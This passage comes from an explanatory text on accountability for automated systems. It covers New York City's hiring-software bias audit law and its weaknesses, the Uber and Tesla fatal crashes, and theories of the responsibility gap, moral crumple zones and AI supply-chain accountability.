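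Nothing suggests that such access had helped before 2018. The three companies had all the access they needed to find the errors, yet they sold the products, and none published accuracy figures for the existing gender tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether employees had never compared the groups or had compared them and failed to persuade their managers. The framework would help with the first problem by making someone ask which groups a product might fail, but it would do less to help employees persuade their managers.

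Auditors who work for a company share its interest in a successful launch, and Raji and colleagues admit that staying objective is difficult. They warn that audits could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They note that internal audits have helped control risks in aviation and medicine, but only as one part of a wider system of checks. Without such checks, a company's managers choose which products to audit, set the standard, receive the report and decide what to do about it. The managers may be a forum in Bovens's sense for the engineers, but not for the company.

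Outside auditors can publish what they find, and their careers do not depend on the company they criticise. But they can only test products they can reach, and they may miss harms that do not show up in the outputs. The quality of their work also varies. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, describes AI audits as poorly defined and lacking widely used standards, so a company's claim that its product has been audited may mean very little.

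Raji and colleagues see internal and external audits as complementary, since the records from an internal audit could later help outside auditors. Third-party audits are meant to combine access with independence, but the assurance they provide depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. A law can also require independent audits, as New York City's does for some hiring software.

There is much better evidence that outside audits change products than that internal audits change launches. Both of Company X's projects are invented, and real companies seldom publish their internal findings. If an internal audit stops a launch, outsiders have no product to test, so successful audits are especially hard to see. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues does not supply the missing evidence, because it included hardly any controlled experiments.

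In one real case, Amsterdam's own tests helped to stop its Smart Check system, but the alderman who stopped it answered to an elected council. The managers of Company X answer to nobody outside the firm for their decision to launch.

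## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission an audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The managers of Company X, by contrast, could keep their audit report private. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers covered by the law must pay for the kind of figures that Buolamwini and Gebru had to collect themselves.

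### What the law requires

The city council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules, which took two rounds of public comment and two postponements. DCWP set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, a shop that uses a program to rank applicants needs an audit if the ranking counts for 40% of the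 decision and the interview and references for 30% each, but not if all three count equally.

The duties fall on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. The city has no power over software companies based elsewhere, although most employers lease their tools from such companies. An employer must do three things:

- commission an audit, no more than a year old, from an independent auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, although the employer pays the fee;
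- post a summary of the results in a clear and conspicuous place on its website;
- notify candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool, and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process. But as Wright and colleagues point out, the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, as disability law sometimes does. Under DCWP guidance, the audit requirement covers jobs located in the city, and fully remote jobs if the employer's only office is there.

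An employer that breaks these rules can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a bad audit result is not a violation. An employer could publish figures showing that its software rejects nearly all Black applicants and keep using it without violating Local Law 144. Other laws prohibit discrimination, but different agencies enforce them. The council relied on publicity instead of penalizing bad results. Applicants could avoid employers with bad results, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer software.

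### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race or ethnicity and for each combination of race and sex.

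People usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, which Çapkurt suggested as a model for Amsterdam. It comes from 1978 federal guidelines, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If the software had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and a federal agency might have investigated. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Comparing a ratio with 0.8 can neither prove unlawful discrimination nor rule it out. The impact ratio is also one of several competing measures of fairness, and it does not measure how well the selected people could do the job.

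Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the proportion of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, a measure that may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's interview rate is a third of the men's. The employer could correctly publish the ratio of 1 without ever calculating the ratio for interviews.

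### When nobody knows an applicant's sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors must report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much this could affect the ratios. Suppose *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the software selected *s* of them, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the software rejected all *x*, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected all *x*. Dividing these limits by the highest reported rate gives limits for the impact ratio.

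Here is the earlier example with 25 more applicants of unknown sex. The men's rate stays at 0.5.

| Assumption about the 25 | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 40/125 = 0.32 | 0.64 |
| All women, all selected | 65/125 = 0.52 | 1.04 |

An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.80 when the true figure was anywhere from 0.64, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule, to 1.04. (At 1.04, women would have the highest rate, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be about 0.96.) The range barely changes if some of the 25 are men.

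Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits lacked it for a large majority of applicants. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios would have been below 0.8 in the worst case.

That case is extreme because it assumes that every missing applicant belonged to the group the researchers were checking. They also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. In the example, about half of the 25 would be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be about 0.71. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers doubt the milder assumption, because earlier work suggests that people who leave out their race or sex differ from those who give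 it. Both percentages count ratios that *could* be below 0.8, so neither estimates how many are. They do show that a published ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool passes.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. The city keeps no central collection, and employers had posted their summaries on careers pages, in privacy policies and in job advertisements. Some later replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. By early November 2024 the researchers had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits, each of a particular tool for a particular kind of job.

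In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone.

This finding and an earlier count by Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8, can both be right. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 4% of ratios are low and are scattered at random, more than half of such audits will include at least one low ratio. An employer could therefore accurately quote one finding and a critic the other.

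Chance also produces some low ratios. If software selects half of all applicants without regard to race, a group of 30 people has about a one in ten chance of a selection rate below 0.4. The law lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removes some of these unreliable figures. Because of this exemption, audits often gave no ratio for Native Hawaiian or Native American applicants, so unfair treatment of them would be hard to see.

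The source of the data is a more serious problem. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law allows an auditor to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if it sets a much stricter cut-off score than the others. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits posted by different employers, and pooling is one likely explanation.

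Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit. Some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, so the resulting ratios don't measure bias in the hiring software. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data used in the remaining 9%.

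Auditors calculated the ratio inconsistently. They are supposed to divide by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of audits contained one that did. Auditors chose the comparison group in different ways, sometimes by excluding very small groups. Employers also left out information that the law requires. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer started using the tool.

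Companies made strong claims despite these gaps. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This resembles ethics washing, except that the company can point to a legal requirement it has met.

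### Why silence does not prove a breach

Most employers have no publicly available audit. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report.

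The figures do not show that nearly every employer is breaking the law, because outsiders cannot tell why an employer appears to have no published audit. The employer may not use such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the definition, as the shop does when it weighs three criteria equally. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students did not look. It may also have commissioned an audit and decided that publishing the results was too risky.

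Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that the public cannot tell whether a silent employer is breaking the law. The uncertainty comes from how the law defines a covered tool. The definition depends on an employer's internal procedures, such as whether it gives a score more weight than an interview, and the employer decides for itself whether those procedures bring the tool within the law. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a non-compliance rate because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

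Null compliance also makes the published results less informative. An employer that expects a bad result can give the software slightly less weight and stop being covered, and one that already has a bad result can keep it private. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive case. The published audits therefore probably look better than a complete set would. Nobody can say how much better, since some employers may publish audits voluntarily for tools that the law does not cover.

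Job seekers are in a worse position than researchers. Someone applying for 50 jobs would have to find and interpret an audit on each employer's website. They would also have nothing to compare the results with, because employers do not publish figures on bias among their human recruiters.

### The auditors' experience

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who carry out these audits and read the public comments on the draft rules. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors had trouble getting the data they thought they needed. They also worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that a dishonest company could pick favourable data or obey the wording while defeating the purpose.

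Auditors have difficulty getting data partly because Local Law 144 does not require software companies to share their training data or models. The employer hires the auditor, but the software company usually holds both. The auditor may therefore have little more access than an outsider would, apart from the applicants' results.

Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool and helped limit the audits to race and sex, although employers have long discriminated on other grounds too, such as age, disability and pregnancy. Much of the law's weakness was therefore visible before it took effect, and some of it resulted from a political choice.

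### A regulator without expertise

Local Law 144 makes employers answerable to a forum in Bovens's sense, because the department can question them and seek penalties. But the department was badly prepared. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this. The commissioner added that the department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

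Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook, and had not consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the rules. No court has confirmed the 17 potential breaches, but the large difference suggests that the department was missing problems in documents it already had.

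The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and found that operators misdirected 75% of calls about hiring software. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025, the period under review, but this is poor evidence that employers were complying. An applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected them, and one who did suspect it would probably have failed to reach the department by telephone. Applicants also cannot sue employers under Local Law 144.

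The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, direct complaints properly, and sometimes interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a program can judge how much the recruiter relies on its score.

Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026, has a reputation for tougher enforcement from his time at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they comply with the laws he enforces. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was telling companies to list their automated hiring tools. Both law firms sell compliance advice, but the department had in fact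 gained money, staff and a new research division by then.

It is still unclear whether the department has penalised anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025. The department's best-known cases under Levine concern other laws. In a speech about prices and wages set by algorithms, *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), Levine described recovering nearly $5 million from Uber and two other delivery companies for underpaying workers. His staff could compare what the companies had paid with a minimum pay rate, but Local Law 144 sets no such figure for hiring.

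Levine also said in the speech that regulators should stop treating "more disclosure" as the solution when companies are much more powerful than individuals. He was not discussing hiring audits and accepted that transparency can play some part, but his objection applies to a law that leaves applicants to protect themselves by reading statistics. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws, so he may enforce this one even if he would have preferred a different design.

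Federal support for the law's approach has weakened. Federal agencies have cut back investigations based on unequal outcomes since an executive order in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs*. An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 probably has less to fear from them than it did in 2023. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form that employers file with the EEOC. HRCI's *Regulatory Agendas Released* (2026) reports that the EEOC has voted to propose abolishing the filing requirement. If the EEOC abolishes it, the city may have to write its own list of categories, and employers will have one less reason to collect the data that audits already lack.

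### Proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws of this kind, several of which would be cheap to implement. For example, employers could send every audit to the enforcing agency, and the agency could publish them all on one website in a standard format and keep the old ones available. This would have saved the researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent, and would let anyone check whether a tool's results had improved from year to year.

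Other recommendations would have auditors cover more groups, explain where their data came from, measure outcomes at the cut-off scores employers actually use, and report how the software treated applicants of unknown race or sex. Suppose an auditor in the earlier example reported that the software had selected 10 of the 25 applicants of unknown sex. If all 25 were women, the women's rate would be 50/125 and their ratio would still be 0.8. The ratio could fall to about 0.64 only if all 10 selected were men and all 15 rejected were women, which is very unlikely. Reporting this one figure would therefore make the published ratio much more believable.

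The researchers also want auditors to have more access to the software and clear rules for when they may say a tool has passed. Companies would have to name the people who reviewed the audit and explain how they responded to it.

The most important proposal is to require employers to register an audit with the agency before they start using a covered tool, with visible penalties for those that do not. This would make employers responsible for coming forward. It would not end null compliance on its own, because an employer could still decide that its tool was not covered and register nothing. A broader definition of covered tools would help, as would requiring employers that consider their hiring software exempt to file a short explanation that an inspector could check.

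None of these repairs would prohibit discriminatory results. Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and it also requires notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A prohibition helps a rejected applicant more than a statistic does, but proving a breach still requires evidence about how the software treats different groups. Audits can supply some of that evidence, so a city or state could reasonably adopt both a prohibition and an audit requirement.

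New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create a city office to oversee AI.

### The case for a weak law

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it produced data that did not exist before. Anyone could test face-analysis software by submitting photographs, but outsiders have no similar way to learn how an employer's software rates thousands of real applicants. Without the law, nobody could have reported that 53% of a large set of audits contained a ratio below 0.8, or that most were missing data on some applicants' race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues have published the results of all 116 audits as a single dataset, along with the program they used to extract them, so others can add to it. The law also brought customers to auditors, who had few before,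 and gave them practice at a task that had no settled methods.

A stricter law might have produced less information at first. If a low ratio had been illegal, employers would have had more reason to hide their tools, and lobbyists would have fought the bill harder. Legislators elsewhere can also see which parts of New York's law failed, and the researchers' recommendations are much more specific than anything critics could have written in 2021.

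The defence is convincing if the law is treated as an experiment, though a central register would have improved it at little cost. It is less convincing about how well the law protected job applicants. Some of the data are random numbers, the employers with the worst results had the most reason to publish nothing, and an applicant rejected by biased software in 2024 is unlikely to have learned of the bias from an audit.

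## Assigning responsibility for two fatal crashes

Prosecutors and courts have to decide who is responsible for a fatal crash, whereas nobody has to decide who caused a particular rejection under New York's hiring law, which gives rejected applicants no right to sue. In two fatal crashes, in Arizona in 2018 and in Florida in 2019, the driver was looking away from the road, the software did not stop the car, and the company had relied on the driver to make up for the software's limits. Arizona prosecutors charged only the driver, while a Florida jury ordered the company to pay $243 million.

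### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the software, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

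| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, at first one that was standing still |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
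| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber had added the one-second pause, which gave no warning to the driver, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely, not just to make it less severe.

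Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during tests. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

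Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later argued that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. On either account she was not watching the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

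Uber had made such a lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it test more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointing at drivers, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award. The testing division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. Uber knew about the risk from jaywalkers, because it trained its drivers to watch for them, but its software did not account for that risk.

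The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These conclusions had no legal force. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

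The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. The prosecutor there found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case without giving reasons (Polk, 2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist reports that her lawyer asked the judge to consider Uber's share of the blame, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

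Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Meyer (2019) reports, so no jury ever examined the company's decisions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot's cruise control was set to 45 mph, but McGee had overridden it by pressing the accelerator, according to CleanTechnica (2025). He testified that the car gave him no warning.

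McGee settled a separate lawsuit (Fortune, 2025), while Benavides's family and Angulo took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and so encouraged McGee to take his eyes off the road (Clyde & Co, *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims*, 2025). Their expert, Mary Cummings, criticized which roads drivers could use Autopilot on, how it monitored them, its collision warnings and emergency braking, and Tesla's failure to warn and train its customers (headings in U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025).

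Tesla (2025) argued that the car had no defect, that McGee alone caused the crash, and that the company had warned him extensively. The argument is serious because McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely and had pressed the accelerator himself. However, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reports that she also let the claim about warnings go to trial, partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

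In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the investor site Fintool. The jury valued the harm at $129 million. Tesla owed its 33% share, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not order anyone to pay the other $86 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

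Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal Eleventh Circuit court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber and other business groups have asked the court to throw out the verdict, partly because they think it would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

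Much of the appeal is about the $200 million in punitive damages. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company with a third of the fault could still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

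The argument about the size of the award is stronger. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The court may have to decide whether to multiply Tesla's share of the compensation or the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce its total bill to about $170 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, so the award would be within the limit.

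### Where responsibility landed

| Who | Choices that contributed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tempe** | | |
| Vasquez | Looked away from the road for a third of the drive | Criminal conviction and probation |
| Uber | Programmed the pause, switched off Volvo's braking, removed the second person and rarely checked on drivers | No charges; a settlement with the family |
| Volvo | Let Uber's system switch off its emergency braking | The NTSB did not list it as a cause |
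| Arizona | Did not review companies' safety plans before they tested cars | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |
| Herzberg | Crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired | She died |
| **Key Largo** | | |
| McGee | Reached for his phone and overrode the cruise control | 67% of the fault; a separate settlement |
| Tesla | Decided where Autopilot would work, how it monitored drivers, and how to warn customers and advertise it | 33% of the fault; $243 million, under appeal |

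Uber arguably had more control over its driver than Tesla had over McGee. Vasquez was an employee whom Uber had trained and could film, discipline or dismiss, while McGee was a customer. Yet Tesla, not Uber, had to defend its decisions in public. The type of proceeding explains much of the difference. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, but a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, and a settlement ends the inquiry into fault. The amount of Uber's settlement is not public, so nobody can compare the financial consequences for the two companies.

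### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person controls what it does. A machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote and that its maker cannot predict. If nobody has enough control over the machine, nobody can fairly be held responsible for its actions. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

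Neither crash fits this description well. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would take Herzberg for a vehicle and then a bicycle, but engineers could expect it to misclassify people sometimes, and Uber had decided what the car would do when that happened. Its engineers chose to make the software discard an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, to make it pause before braking, and not to account for jaywalkers. Uber changed all three after the crash, and in its own simulation the new version started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had the benefit of hindsight by then, but the simulation shows that the company had control over these choices.

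The Florida case is even weaker evidence for the gap. By 2019, drivers' overreliance on automation was a known danger. The NTSB had found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to an earlier fatal crash in Florida, in 2016, which also involved a Tesla on Autopilot. It then asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention.

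A defender of Matthias could fairly reply that these early systems had many handwritten rules, and that the responsibility gap will grow in future cars as learning replaces those rules. But foreseeing the general kind of accident is often enough to make someone negligent, even if they could not foresee the details. The gap would be widest for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. Uber's case was closer to the familiar problem of many hands, since the NTSB attributes the design decisions to the company's testing division and not to any individual.

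### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described an almost opposite danger, that people will hold someone responsible for a system they had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light misled the operators about whether a valve was closed.

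The Tempe case fits this idea fairly well. Vasquez was the only person convicted. Her job was to watch for failures in a system that usually worked, and research has consistently found that people are very bad at this. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention *automation complacency*, and notes that it gets worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Uber relied on her to catch emergencies, but programmed its software not to alert her for a second after it had recognised one.

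But Elish's crumple zone involves misplaced blame, and Vasquez deserved some of the blame. She could have braked at any time, and complacency does not explain why she had a television show playing. Her conviction was unfair mainly because no one else was convicted. It is easier to defend as a judgement on her conduct than as an account of who caused Herzberg's death.

The Florida jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault but also held Tesla partly responsible. Such verdicts are rare. Fortune reported before the trial that suits over Tesla crashes often ended in dismissal or a settlement. After a Tesla on Autopilot killed two people in California in 2019, prosecutors charged the driver in what was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system, according to LAist. Criminal law seems to turn drivers into crumple zones more easily than civil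 law does, perhaps because it is much easier to prove that a driver looked away than that a company's decisions amounted to a crime.

### Designing systems so that someone can answer

Companies can make several choices in advance that would help investigators find out who was responsible, and some of these would also prevent accidents.

The simplest accountability mechanism is to name an owner for each decision that affects safety. A record of Uber's one-second pause could have listed the engineer who proposed it, the manager who approved it, the false alarms it was meant to prevent, and what would protect a pedestrian in the meantime. Anyone signing it would have had to state that the only protection was an attentive driver. The owner of that decision would then have had a reason to object when Uber removed the second person from each car. If a company made junior staff the owners, they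 could themselves take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, so an owner needs the power to stop a test.

Event logs are the main reason anyone knows what happened in Tempe. They revealed what Uber's software did and contradicted Vasquez's story about the tablet. Logs are less useful if only the company can read them. In the Florida case, Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered it from a chip in the car, as the Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla argued in its motion that the judge should not have let the jury hear evidence about the data. Storing a copy with an independent body, or giving crash victims a right to the data, would prevent such disputes.

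Both companies monitored drivers in some way. Uber's cameras recorded Vasquez looking down but alerted nobody. After the crash, Uber installed a system that warns drivers who look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The report helps with accountability as well as safety, because a supervisor who ignores repeated warnings shares responsibility for what happens. In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking elsewhere.

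Finally, a human overseer needs enough time to act. Uber's alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. The car needed about 60 feet to stop, according to the NTSB's braking figures, so even a perfect driver could not have used the warning. A better design would have alerted Vasquez when the software kept reclassifying an object ahead, which it began doing more than five seconds before the impact. That would have caused more false alarms, and drivers might have learned to ignore them, as the operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine did. Slowing the car whenever the software was uncertain would have avoided that problem, because it would not have depended on the driver.

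Overseers also need the authority to act on what they see. Vasquez could take control of the car but had no authority to put a second person back in it. Someone with authority over the whole test programme needed to monitor drivers' behaviour, and Uber had given that job to a manager who was also responsible for operations.

### How developers pass responsibility along

The Volvo's disabled automatic braking shows how combining two companies' products can create a hazard even when each works largely as its makers intended. Uber and Volvo had seen the incompatibility between their systems as a reason to switch one off. Within nine months of the crash, their engineers had changed the radar frequencies and set rules for which system's braking command should take priority, so that both systems could run together.

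David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied the attitudes behind such failures in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). They interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about questions from responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought these questions were not theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power or ability to answer them. The maker of a general-purpose component might leave the question of harm to its users, while the users might assume the maker had dealt with it. Companies also left some responsible AI work to low-status staff.

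Widder and Nafus trace this partly to *modularity*, the practice of building software from separate parts that developers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems possible, but it also gives developers an acceptable reason not to ask what happens elsewhere. A developer who writes software for detecting people may not know whether a customer will use it in a shop or a car. Widder and Nafus's interviews cannot show how common this attitude is or how often it leads to harm, but they help explain why ethics checklists can fail even when developers take them seriously. Checklists are usually designed as if the person filling them in could see and control the whole system.

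Their alternative is *located accountability*, an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Developers would start from their own position and take responsibility for the relationships they have, instead of pretending to oversee everything. The maker of the detection software could ask customers how they planned to use it, warn them that it performed badly at night, and refuse some sales. This is more realistic than asking every developer to foresee every harm. It still needs some outside pressure, because developers who ask awkward questions may lose sales to competitors who don't ask them.

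### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive supplies some of that pressure. It was adopted in 2024 and is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers before anything goes wrong, whereas this directive decides who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. Liability remains strict, so the victim has to prove a defect but not that anyone was careless.

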